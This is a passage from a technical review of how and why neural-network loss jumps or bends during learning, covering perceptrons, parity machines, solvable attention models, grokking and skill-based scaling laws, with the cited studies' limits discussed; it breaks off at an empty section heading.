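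The typical number reaches zero earlier, at 1.245, because a few unusual datasets leave a huge number of imperfect students and pull up the average. Finding this threshold requires averaging the logarithm of the number of survivors, which physicists do with the replica method. The threshold cannot be below 1, because each label carries at most one bit and the teacher has N independent binary weights.

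The replica method was not rigorous, and mathematicians took a long time to confirm the result. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that with 2.0821 examples per weight, almost certainly no other perceptron fits. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved the replica formulas for a broad class of models that includes this one, and these formulas give a threshold of 1.249 examples per weight.

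The noise-free student makes no training errors on either side of the threshold, so its training loss stays at zero and only its loss on new examples jumps.

### Is classification error a thresholded score?

A sceptic could object that the metric causes this jump too. The perceptron outputs only the sign of its sum, so each classification is either right or wrong, like an answer scored by exact match. Perhaps the student improves smoothly, and taking the sign hides the improvement.

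The error averaged over all inputs is arccos(R)/π, which is a continuous function of R even though the error on any single input is either 0 or 1. The average error therefore jumps only because R jumps, from 0.58 to 1, as the share of correct weights goes from 79% to 100%. Any score that is continuous in R and differs between these two values must jump too, including the count of correct weights.

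We can also keep the score and change the student. Suppose that teacher and student have real-valued weights, with the length of each arrow fixed at √N. The error is still arccos(R)/π, but the share of students with overlap R is now proportional to (1 − R²)^(N/2). In the high-noise limit, minimising the new f gives

generalization error = arctan(π/x)/π.

This is 0.34 at x = 1.69 and 0.31 at x = 2.08, then declines roughly as 1/x, without a jump. The score is the same in both cases, so the score alone cannot be the cause.

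The sceptic does have a point about the sign, because at high noise the jump depends on it. Suppose the weights are binary but the network outputs the sum itself, and training minimises the squared error, which is proportional to 1 − R. With x scaled to match, f becomes x(1 − R) − s(R), and its minimum is at R = tanh x, which changes smoothly with x. The squared error lacks the steep rise of arccos R just below R = 1, so almost-perfect students are no longer so unlikely. The sign matters here because it is part of the loss that training minimises, not because of how someone scores the student afterwards.

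At low noise even that dependence disappears. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1991) finds a jump to perfect generalization at every temperature when the output is a sign. When the output is the plain sum, it finds a jump from poor to good generalization at low temperatures, beyond which the error decays exponentially. The second case is probably the cleanest answer to the objection, since neither the network nor its loss contains a threshold.

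### Adding hidden units

The loss can also jump when the weights are not restricted to +1 and −1, as it does in networks with a layer of hidden units between input and output.

A committee machine outputs the majority vote of several perceptrons. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) studied committees with very many members. They found that the error drops suddenly when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights, whether the weights are binary or continuous. When the number of examples is proportional only to the much smaller number of inputs, the error levels off at a nonzero value.

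A committee's error can also jump more than once. Kinzel describes a committee with three members and binary weights that learns from a single teacher perceptron. At first the three members have the same overlap with the teacher, and the error declines continuously. Then one member suddenly matches the teacher exactly, and the error drops. With more examples a second member matches it too, and the error drops to zero. Two correct votes always decide the majority, so the third member's weights no longer matter. Its overlap is then 0, because most choices of weights have an overlap near zero.

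A parity machine can have either kind of transition, depending on how many hidden units it has. Each of its K hidden units is a perceptron with its own share of the inputs, and the output is the product of their signs. If one hidden unit is wrong, the output is wrong, but if two are wrong, the output is right again. When each unit has overlap R with the corresponding unit of the teacher,

generalization error = ½[1 − (1 − 2arccos(R)/π)^K].

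For small R this is about ½ − ½(2R/π)^K. With real-valued weights, the share of students with overlap R falls as exp(−NR²/2) near R = 0. In the high-noise limit, the effective energy near R = 0 is therefore

f(R) ≈ constant + R²/2 − (x/2)(2R/π)^K.

For K = 1 the last term is proportional to R, which tilts the curve, so learning starts with the first examples. For K = 2 both terms are proportional to R², and the minimum at R = 0 becomes a maximum when x passes π²/4 (about 2.47). At this second-order transition, R starts to grow continuously from zero, and the error, which had stayed at ½, starts to fall linearly.

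For K = 3 or more, R^K is much smaller than R² near zero, so R = 0 remains a valley however large x becomes. Learning requires a separate valley farther out, which makes the transition first-order. With K = 3, using the full formulas instead of the approximation, the outer valley becomes the deeper one at x ≈ 4.55. At that point the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.93 and the error drops from 0.50 to 0.28.

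The poor state eventually disappears in the binary perceptron, but it never does in a parity machine with three or more hidden units. No single hidden unit can improve the output while the others are still at chance, so small changes starting from zero overlap bring no improvement.

Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, derive the same division at lower noise for a wide class of two-layer networks. For a parity machine with two hidden units and no noise, their formula gives a continuous transition at π²/8, or about 1.23, examples per weight. With three or more hidden units, the transition is always discontinuous, and its position has to be computed numerically. They call the sudden start of generalization an "Aha effect". Kinzel points out that before generalization starts, a noise-free student can already reproduce all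 its training examples, whose number is proportional to N, and still do no better than chance on new ones.

Schottky and Krey also found that most of these transitions still occur when some training labels are wrong. If a fraction p of the labels is flipped and the student's assumed noise level matches, the number of examples is effectively multiplied by (1 − 2p)². With 10% of labels wrong, this factor is 0.64, and the threshold for two hidden units rises from 1.23 to about 1.93 examples per weight.

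### What actual training algorithms do

These results describe equilibrium, the distribution that the random training process would reach if it ran long enough. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* compares the approximate theory with Monte Carlo simulations, which change weights at random and accept or reject each change according to the temperature. The simulations matched the theory quantitatively at high temperatures but only qualitatively at low ones.

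When there are two competing valleys, however, reaching equilibrium can take exponentially long. Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, argue that a learner then leaves the state in which it has memorised its examples only when that state becomes unstable. At high noise, the threshold for an initially untrained binary perceptron would then be 2.08 instead of 1.69. Without noise, it would be about 1.492 instead of 1.245. Lucibello and Malatesta find that the poor state disappears at the higher value.

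Other algorithms also fail at about the same number of examples per weight. Barbier and colleagues analyse approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimate of every weight from all the examples. It generalizes perfectly only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine the teacher completely, but the algorithm does not find it. Barbier and colleagues left open whether any other efficient algorithm could. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) reports that four heuristic algorithms fail in a similar range, from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight, and solve the problem outside it. Part of that range lies below 1.245, where exponentially many students fit the data, so a solution can be hard to find even when many exist.

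An algorithm can also avoid the jump. In *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space*, Rosen-Zvi and Kanter (2001) trained a perceptron with continuous weights and rounded them to the allowed discrete values only to make predictions. The error fell quickly but smoothly, and a network of finite size reached perfect learning. The first-order transition is a property of the equilibrium distribution over binary students, which this method never samples from.

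A sudden drop can also occur without an equilibrium transition. Kinzel describes a two-layer network with three hidden units, trained on each example once with a small gradient step. The error falls at first, stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops. In the large-system limit, the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations. During the plateau, they are near a point that attracts them from almost every direction but repels them weakly along one or a few. They drift away slowly, then faster. The overlaps change continuously throughout, and the length of the plateau depends on where training started.

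## Does the loss also jump in solvable models of attention and grokking?

The binary perceptron has a true jump in its loss, but it is very different from a language model because its weights can only be +1 or −1 and it has no attention. Lavie and colleagues solved a single attention layer with real-valued weights in much the same way. As the amount of training data grows, the loss jumps with standard attention but only bends with a simplified, linear version.

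### Copying the previous token

The input is a sequence of L random tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of size V. The correct output at each position is the previous token, except at the first position, where it is the last token of the sequence. In the main experiments, L = 25 and V = 5. Language models need the same operation for the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

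The attention weights form an L × L matrix, whose entry in row a and column b is the weight that position a gives to position b. For each position, the layer sums all the tokens, weighted by that position's row, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that it also learns.

With 25 positions, the attention matrix has 625 entries. Two numbers are enough to describe it, because the tokens are random and the task treats all the irrelevant positions alike. Lavie and colleagues therefore write

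attention matrix = c₁ × uniform pattern + c₂ × copy pattern.

The uniform pattern weights all positions equally, and the copy pattern weights only the previous position. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are the order parameters.

The effective energy comes from averaging over all settings of the network's weights that produce a given attention matrix. It balances the size of the weights that the matrix requires against how well the matrix predicts the labels, and prediction counts for more as the number of training sequences, P, grows.

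### Two valleys with softmax attention

Standard attention computes a raw score for each position and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The weights in each row are therefore positive and add to 1. If A is the weight on the previous position and B the weight on each of the others, then A + (L − 1)B = 1, so a single number describes the pattern. A convenient choice is the gap between the raw scores, g = ln(A/B).

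For L = 25, V = 5 and the noise level of the experiments, the energy becomes

s = 0.96g² − (P/37.5) · A²/(A² + 24B² + 6/P),

and the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(−375s). (Both weight scales in the theory are 1 here, which reproduces the thresholds that Lavie and colleagues give for linear attention.)

The first term penalizes a large score gap, and the second rewards predicting the labels. In the second term's denominator, 24B² represents interference from the 24 irrelevant tokens, and 6/P represents the penalty on the output matrix, which matters less as the amount of data grows.

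Without the 6/P, the fraction in the second term is 1/(1 + 24e^(−2g)), a sigmoid in g. A small gap brings almost no benefit, because the irrelevant tokens together outweigh the previous one. The benefit rises steeply around g = 1.6 and then levels off. Subtracting this sigmoid from a parabola gives two valleys when P is in the right range, one close to uniform attention and one with substantial copying.

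The table follows the lower of the two valleys. Uniform attention would put 4% on the previous token, and a network that always assigns one fifth to each of the five tokens has a squared error of 0.80.

| Training sequences | Lowest valley | Attention on the previous token | Squared error per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | near uniform | 5% | 0.75 |
| just below 276 | near uniform | 6% | 0.74 |
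| just above 276 | copying | 19% | 0.38 |
| 300 | copying | 22% | 0.31 |
| 800 | copying | 36% | 0.09 |

At about 276 sequences, the order parameter jumps and the squared error falls by almost half. Lavie and colleagues put the jump at about 300, which is also the smallest dataset size above 276 at which they trained networks. Just 19% of the attention is enough to nearly halve the error because the other 81% is spread over 24 random tokens, which partly cancel out, and the output matrix can scale up what remains.

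The loss jumps at the switch even though the two valleys have the same energy there, because the copying state has larger weights and a smaller error. In the near-uniform state, the score gap adds 0.14 to the energy and predicting the labels subtracts 0.39. In the copying state, these terms are 2.79 and 3.04. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the weights, and this sum is continuous at a first-order transition, but the error on its own is not. The jump doesn't come from a threshold in the scoring, because the squared error is a smooth function of the attention weights.

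The number 375 in the exponent acts as the system's size. It is large enough that, at equilibrium, the share of networks in the copying state would rise from 10% to 90% within about one additional training sequence. The barrier between the valleys is 0.056 high, so a network is about a billion times less likely to be on top of it than in either valley. The near-uniform valley remains until about 297 sequences, so between 276 and 297 a network that starts near uniform attention could get stuck in it.

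The sigmoid also explains how the threshold depends on the sequence length L. For the previous token to stand out against L − 1 others, the score gap has to be about ½ ln L, and the penalty for that gap grows as ln²L. The benefit is proportional to P/L, so it matches the penalty when P is proportional to L ln²L, which is the scaling that Lavie and colleagues derive.

### A kink and a crossover with linear attention

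Linear attention leaves out the softmax and divides the raw scores by L. The weights can then be zero or negative, and c₁ and c₂ can vary independently. Theorists often study this version because the mathematics is easier.

When all its attention weights are zero, the layer outputs zeros whatever its input. Reversing the sign of the whole attention matrix doesn't change the fit, because the output matrix can reverse its sign too. The energy is therefore the same at (c₁, c₂) and (−c₁, −c₂), so its slope at the origin is zero. Close to the origin, the penalty for nonzero coefficients and the benefit from them are both proportional to the square of the coefficients. The parity machine with two hidden units has the same balance, and in both models the transition is second-order.

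The origin becomes unstable in the uniform direction first because the uniform pattern has a smaller penalty. At L = 25 and V = 5, the penalty for a copy pattern is about 35 times that for a uniform pattern of the same overall size. The formula puts the threshold at 23 training sequences. From there, c₁ grows continuously from zero, and the loss starts to fall with a kink.

Lavie and colleagues interpret this first stage as the network learning to use the token frequencies in its context. It does learn this, but the frequencies account for little of the drop in loss. A network that outputs zeros has a squared error of 1 per position. Outputting a constant one fifth for each token reduces the error to 0.80, and uniform attention can reduce it to 0.77 at best. The network needs attention even to output that constant, because it has no bias term, a constant that most networks can add to their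 output. The kink in the loss is real, but it occurs mostly because the network learns to output one fifth for each token.

Copying comes later and without a second transition. Uniform attention already includes the previous token, so the two patterns overlap, and once c₁ is nonzero it tilts the energy in favour of a nonzero c₂. In an appendix, Lavie and colleagues show the effect with a simpler energy:

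s = ½r₁c₁² + ½r₂c₂² − Jc₁c₂ + fourth-order terms.

When c₁ is nonzero and c₂ is still small, the minimum is at c₂ ≈ Jc₁/r₂. As the data increase, r₂ falls and c₂ grows, fastest around the point where r₂ would reach zero, which is about 322 sequences for the copying task. If J were zero, c₂ would stay at zero until that point and then start growing with a kink of its own. Any nonzero J smooths the kink into a crossover.

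The data needed for copying grows as L^(3/2)V^(1/2) with linear attention and as L ln²L with softmax. Lavie and colleagues describe softmax's improvement as a factor of order √(LV), but the logarithms offset much of it at realistic lengths. With V = 5 and the other settings unchanged, their formulas give about 1,850 sequences for softmax and 2,660 for linear attention at L = 100, and about 39,000 and 85,000 at L = 1,000. Softmax therefore needs less data by a factor of 1.4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, while √(LV) is about 22 and 71.

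### Did trained networks follow the theory?

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They first used Adam, a standard optimiser, and then Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with weight decay and random noise at every step. Given enough time, Langevin sampling produces each possible network with the probability the theory assigns to it.

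Results from both methods agreed well with the predicted order parameters and loss. With softmax attention, the copying coefficient and the loss jumped together near 300 sequences. With linear attention, c₁ rose first, then declined beyond about 400 sequences while c₂ rose. When Lavie and colleagues varied the sequence length and the vocabulary, the boundaries between high and low loss moved roughly as the formulas predict. They also checked whether two patterns are enough, and with softmax attention the two accounted for essentially the whole trained attention matrix. With linear attention they also did under Adam, but under Langevin sampling the match dropped during the crossover, staying above 80%.

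The experiments are consistent with the theory's prediction that uniform attention in the linear layer begins at 23 sequences, although they cannot locate the onset more precisely than between 20 and 60. The only dataset sizes tested near the predicted onset were 20, 60 and 100, and an appendix says that the attention pattern departs from zero at around 20. The description of the experiments also mentions a transition at about 100, but that number is not a measurement of the onset, because the pattern shown for 100 illustrates the state after the transition.

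The softmax runs are also limited by their dataset sizes, which skipped from 275 to 300 sequences. If the energy above is right, a network starting near uniform attention can get stuck only between 276 and 297 sequences. Every softmax network trained with Adam reached the lowest valley, but none was trained in that range, so these runs don't show whether networks get stuck there. The experiments also did not test for hysteresis and could not measure a transition width of about one sequence.

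With linear attention, some networks got stuck. The Adam runs formed two groups with different final losses, and Lavie and colleagues report only the group with the lower loss. They selected runs by loss alone, without looking at the order parameters, so they did not choose runs for fitting the predicted attention pattern. Still, the published curves show only where successful training ends up. The Langevin runs are not a fully independent check either, because each started where Adam had stopped and could have stayed in the same basin of the loss.

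The theory describes the most probable network, not how training reaches it. It covers one layer with one attention head, in the limit of very wide embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network). The experiments used a width of 10,000. The theory also assumes strong noise, so that an average over all possible inputs can replace the particular training set. Under that assumption, the training loss and the test loss are nearly equal, and both jump. Lavie and colleagues wrote equations for several layers but have not solved them, so we don't know whether the jump still occurs when a second layer uses the copied tokens to complete an induction head.

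### In grokking, the loss bends

Ringel, who worked on the copying result, had earlier applied a related theory to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but performs poorly on new ones for a long time before suddenly improving. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies two tasks. In one, the network learns a function with a linear and a cubic part, both of which depend only on the input's component along a hidden direction. In the other, it adds two numbers modulo a prime.

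Grokking usually refers to a curve over training time, but the theory describes networks that have reached equilibrium, so the control parameter is the amount of data, the noise or the number of hidden units. Lowering the noise has much the same effect as adding data.

The order parameter describes a single hidden unit. In the first task, it is the overlap of the unit's weights with the hidden direction. As the noise falls, the energy changes as it does in any first-order transition, until its valleys near overlaps of +1 and −1 are as deep as the one at zero.

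But the hidden units do not all switch at once. The pull towards the hidden direction comes from the network's remaining error. Once a few units have aligned with that direction, the error is smaller and the pull on the others is weaker. If all of them switched, too little error would remain to hold them there. The network therefore enters a mixed phase in which only some units have aligned, and their share grows gradually as the noise falls. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water vapour in a shrinking container. Droplets form at a certain pressure, but each one slightly relieves the pressure, so the vapour condenses gradually.

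As a result, individual units jump while the loss does not. When a unit switches, its overlap jumps from about 0 to about 1. The error has a kink where its decline begins, but it falls continuously from its old value. In the calculation for addition modulo 401, the mixed phase begins at a noise level of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this range, the root-mean-square error falls from 1 to 0.7. This is still a loss transition, since the loss has a kink in the large-system limit, but a plot of the loss alone could easily be mistaken for that of a second-order transition. The separate peaks that develop in the distribution of overlaps reveal the difference.

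In the large-system limit, the number of hidden units, the input dimension and the amount of data all go to infinity at different rates. The number of hidden units grows as the square of the input dimension in the cubic task and as its fourth power in the addition task, and the noise and weight decay are adjusted to match. For the cubic task, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several scales. As the networks grew, the threshold for learning the cubic part, at a noise level of about 0.18, became sharper, and the distribution of overlaps moved towards the predicted one. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas roughly half a million would be needed according to the theory of infinitely wide networks with fixed features. Apparently they find the hidden direction from the linear part of the function, which is easy to learn, and then reuse it for the cubic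 part.

For addition, the evidence is more theoretical. Rubin and colleagues added an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights to make the equations separate. They compared the solution with another researcher's earlier experiments instead of running their own.

The theory also leaves out delayed generalization, the defining feature of grokking. It averages over all possible inputs, and for addition the training set contains every pair of numbers, so training and test error don't differ. To see whether the same transition produces delayed generalization, Rubin and colleagues trained networks on only 600 examples of the cubic task for 7 million passes through the data. They made the networks narrower to bring on the transition. There was no sign of the new valleys with 2,800 hidden units, but they appeared with 1,400 and 700. At 700 units, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly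 for a long time and then dropped sharply. This supports a link between the equilibrium transition and grokking over time, but the evidence comes from simulations of one task, with a single input dimension and dataset size.

### Attention by position or by meaning

The first sharp transition that theorists derived for an attention layer is a switch between attending by position and attending by content. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) uses a teacher and a student, as in the perceptron models. Each input has only two tokens, both random vectors with d entries. The teacher mixes the tokens with a weighted average of two attention matrices, a fixed one that depends only on the tokens' positions and another that depends on their content. The student is a softmax attention layer with a single trainable weight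 vector, which can align with a positional encoding or with the teacher's weights for content.

The order parameters are the two overlaps of the student's weights, one with the position code and one with the teacher's weights. Only the first is nonzero in the positional state, and only the second in the semantic state. The control parameter is the number of training examples divided by d, in the limit where both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Below a critical ratio, the positional state has the lower training loss, and above it the semantic state does. The more the teacher relies on position, the more data the switch requires.

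At the critical ratio, one overlap jumps to zero and the other jumps away from zero. The lowest training loss, which here includes a penalty on the weights, can have a kink but not a jump, because the switch happens where the two states have equal training loss. The error on new inputs can differ between the two states, and it drops at the switch. Someone who watched only the training loss could miss the transition, even though the student has changed how it solves the task.

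Even after the drop, attention does not immediately outperform a simpler model. Cui and colleagues compared the student with a linear layer that can mix tokens only by position. In the case they plotted, the linear layer has the lower test error as long as the student is in the positional state. In every setting they tried, the student overtook the linear layer only at or beyond the switch.

Cui and colleagues ran experiments using vectors with 1,000 entries, and the results were close to the theory. However, they started gradient descent near the position code to reach the positional state, and at the teacher's own weights, which a real learner would not know, to reach the semantic state. From random starting points, training could end in either state or get stuck somewhere else. Their result is therefore about which state is best, and how training would reach it remains open. Lavie and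 colleagues went further on this point, since their softmax networks reached the copying state without starting near it. Cui and colleagues' derivation is also not fully rigorous, because it assumes that a particular message-passing algorithm converges.

Cui and colleagues also trained a small transformer to count how often each letter in a sequence of 15 occurs in that sequence. They found two stable solutions. In one, the attention hardly depends on the letters, and the layers after it do the counting. In the other, identical letters attend to each other. To reach each solution, they blocked the network from using either the letters or the positions during training, then removed the block and confirmed that further training barely changed the weights. Both solutions get close to 100% of new sequences right, so a network could switch from one to the other with almost no change in accuracy.

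## How can many abrupt gains add up to a smooth total loss?

A binary perceptron has one rule to learn, so its whole loss drops when it finds the rule. A language model has a huge number of facts and procedures to learn, and each matters for only a small share of the text. Its total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each one abruptly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They suppose that prediction relies on a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling one fact or carrying out one algorithm. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and each sample of text needs only one. The share of samples that need the kth skill is

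p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1).

Here α sets how quickly the skills get rarer, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. (This α is unrelated to the number of examples per weight in the perceptron.) Suppose the loss on a sample is b if the network lacks the required skill and a lower value, a, if it has it. A network with the first n skills then has

total loss = a + (b − a) × (summed frequency of the skills it lacks),

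and the summed frequency is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

With α = 0.4, the most frequent skill matters for 32% of samples and the 101st for 0.05%. When a network that already has the first hundred skills learns the next one, the loss on the samples that need it drops from b to a, but the part of the total loss that training can still remove shrinks by only 0.4%.

Michaud and colleagues need further assumptions to derive how the loss falls with model size or data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). If a network must see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, then D training examples are enough to learn about D^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the removable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its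 frequency. With α = 0.4, halving the removable loss takes 5.7 times as many parameters or 11 times as much data.

### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, a dataset they built to have this structure. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 random task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three task bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The subtasks occur with power-law frequencies, again with α = 0.4.

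They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped, earlier for frequent subtasks than for rare ones. The average loss over all subtasks fell roughly as a power law in training steps, dataset size and network size. The curve against network size was the noisiest, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

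The experiment shows that a sum of sudden drops can produce a smooth power law in a trained network. But Michaud and colleagues assumed the all-or-nothing skills in their formula rather than deriving them from how a network trains.

### Why a skill waits and then rises

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, give such a derivation for the same task. They represent skill k by a function g_k. If the control bits select subtask k, g_k is +1 or −1 depending on the parity of that subtask's three bits. Otherwise it is 0. The correct output is the sum of these functions times a fixed scale S. Only one function is nonzero on any input, so the skills can't interfere with each other.

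Their model has the skill functions built in and has to learn only how strongly to use each one:

output = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + a_N b_N g_N.

The strength of skill k is R_k = a_k b_k, which serves as an order parameter for that skill. The loss on inputs from subtask k is ½(S − R_k)². Each strength is a product of two parameters because a two-layer network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the other.

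Gradient descent with a small learning rate η changes a_k at the rate ηp_k·b_k(S − R_k), and b_k at the rate ηp_k·a_k(S − R_k). While both are small, each slows down the other. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength follows

dR_k/dt = 2ηp_k·R_k(S − R_k).

This is the equation for logistic growth, familiar from populations that multiply until they run out of room. If the strength starts at R₀, the solution is

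R_k/S = 1/(1 + (S/R₀ − 1)·exp(−2ηp_k S t)).

At first the strength grows exponentially, but it is so small that the loss hardly changes. The strength then rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at S.

### How abrupt is one skill?

The strength reaches half of its final value when the exponential has shrunk to 1/(S/R₀ − 1), which happens at time ln(S/R₀ − 1)/(2ηp_k S). The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9, or 4.39, divided by the same 2ηp_k S. Dividing the width by the half-way time gives

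4.39/ln(S/R₀ − 1).

The ratio of a skill's rise time to the wait for its half-way point does not depend on the skill's frequency or the learning rate, because both cancel. Rare skills come later than frequent ones and rise more slowly, in the same proportion. Only a smaller starting strength lowers the ratio and makes the rise more abrupt, and the effect is just logarithmic. The ratio is 0.64 if the strength starts at a thousandth of its target and 0.21 if it starts at a billionth. A ratio of 0.1 would require a starting strength of about 10⁻¹⁹ of the target. Nam and colleagues start their power-law simulations at a hundredth of the target, where the ratio is 0.96, so the rise takes nearly as long as the wait.

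The ratio goes to zero only as the initial strength R₀ does, so the rise becomes a true jump in time only in that limit. For any fixed R₀, the rise is a crossover, however many skills the task contains. When the per-token loss decays exponentially, the rise in exact match narrows in the same logarithmic way, with the length of the answer in place of S/R₀. In this model, though, the loss on the skill also follows the S-shaped curve, so no change of metric would remove the S shape.

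### Summing over skills

The loss on subtask k depends on frequency and time only through their product, p_k t. The total loss is therefore a sum of terms p_k·ℓ(p_k t), with the same function ℓ for every skill. If there are very many skills, we can replace the sum by an integral over k. Substituting k = v·t^(1/(α+1)) then takes all dependence on time out of the integral, and what remains is

total loss = constant × t^(−α/(α+1)).

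The power law in data has the same exponent. Because the skill functions are built in, the model can learn a skill from a single example. The chance that a dataset of D examples contains none from subtask k is about exp(−p_k D), which is again a function of frequency times resource. A model with room for the N most frequent skills eventually learns exactly those, so its loss falls with size as N^(−α). If compute is N times t, it is best to train just long enough to learn the Nth skill. Training time t then grows in proportion to N^(α+1), and the loss falls as compute to the power −α/(α+2).

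The total is smooth partly because many skills are rising at once. With α = 0.6 and a starting strength of a thousandth, the formula puts roughly the 85th to the 127th skills between 10% and 90% of their final strength when the 100th is half learned. With a starting strength of a billionth, about 14 skills would still be in that range. Nam and colleagues describe training as stage-like if one skill finishes before the next begins. This can hold for the first few skills, but later ones overlap because the gaps between successive skills shrink relative to the time elapsed, while the time each skill takes to rise does not shrink relative to it.

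In the derivation of the power law, the shape of ℓ affects only the constant. Nam and colleagues make the same point in an appendix, where they replace each product a_k b_k with a single parameter w_k. The strength of a skill is then S(1 − exp(−ηp_k t)), which rises without an initial plateau and gradually slows. The width of this rise is 3.2 times its half-way time. Yet this model has the same power laws in time, data and size as the original. So a smooth total loss is compatible with jumps in its parts, but it isn't evidence for them.

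A power law this clean also needs a very long list of skills if α is small. With α = 0.1, the simulated loss of a model with 50,000 skills clearly departs from the predicted line, because the skills beyond the 50,000th would still make up a noticeable share of the total.

### Predicting five skills from one

A real network does not start out with the skill functions. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues added one adjustable constant for each resource and fitted these constants to a two-layer network trained on a single parity problem. They then used the same constants to predict when a network would learn each of five skills with α = 0.6.

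For time, the constant slows the model down by a factor of 22. For data, a skill needs 800 examples of its own, and for size, it needs four hidden units. The table applies these constants to the five frequencies.

| Skill | Share of examples | Half-way time, relative to the first skill | Dataset that contains 800 examples of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 |
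| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 12,400 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 17,700 |

The trained networks learned the skills in this order and at about the predicted times and dataset sizes. This is a decent test because the fit used no data from the five-skill runs. The agreement also suggests that the skills barely interfere with each other in the network, although the network, unlike the model, could have mixed them.

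The shapes of the curves agree less well. During training, the network starts to learn each skill about when the model does but takes longer to finish. Nam and colleagues attribute this to several hidden units sharing a skill and maturing at different speeds. As the amount of data grows, however, the network's skill strength rises more abruptly than the model's, which climbs from 10% to 90% as the number of examples of a skill increases from 152 to 792. They suspect that a network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise.

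Results for network size varied most between runs. With ten hidden units, the model predicts two complete skills and half of a third. Most of the networks that Nam and colleagues list learned the first two skills and between 50% and 92% of the third. But one network skipped the third skill and learned most of the fourth, and another failed on the second.

They also trained a small transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. The time each skill took to reach 5% of its full strength grew in proportion to k^1.9, as the formula predicts.

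### Weights that grow while the loss stands still

The factor of 22 represents the work of finding which three bits matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already studied this search by itself, using a single parity problem. The search is hard because a wrong guess gives no feedback. The parity of any other set of bits is uncorrelated with the answer, even if the set contains two of the right three.

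They trained fifteen kinds of network on problems with 10 to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 were relevant. For every combination of network and problem, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy at some learning rate. In nearly all the networks, loss and accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. The exceptions were two wide networks with a polynomial activation function, whose error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

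The network seems to make gradual progress toward the right bits during the plateau rather than finding them by random search. A random search would succeed early by luck in some runs, but Barak and colleagues saw no early success in a million runs. They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew gradually throughout the plateau, and it looked different when they trained on pure noise.

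For one idealised network they could solve the equations. It splits the input into three groups of m bits, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the three sums. (This is the parity machine with three hidden units, except that it outputs the product itself instead of the sign.) All weights start at 1. Training on the average over all inputs leaves the irrelevant weights alone, and each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

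dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

The loss in this calculation keeps falling as agreement with the right answer increases, so the weights grow to infinity at t = 1. The table below combines this growth with the error formula for parity machines, for groups of 10,000 bits.

| Time elapsed | Relevant weight | Overlap with the right answer, per group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.02 | 50% |
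| 90% | 10 | 0.10 | 49.99% |
| 98% | 50 | 0.45 | 48.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.71 | 44% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.995 | 9% |

The relevant weights grow tenfold before the error moves by a fiftieth of a percentage point. Barak and colleagues prove that the share of training time left once the error has fallen to 49% is at most of order 1/√m, or m^(1−k/2) for k groups. The plateau's share of training time therefore approaches 100% as m grows. In Nam and colleagues' model, the strength grows exponentially, and the rise narrows only logarithmically. Here the growth rate itself increases with the weight, so the rise narrows much faster.

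Barak's Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases continuously, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For parity, a gentler score would reveal much less of the progress than this comparison suggests. At 98% of the time in the table, the squared error would still be within 1% of its starting value, even with the output scaled as well as possible. The product of three weak signals is nearly useless as a prediction under any reasonable score, so one has to look at the weights to see the progress.

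### Many sharp steps, proved

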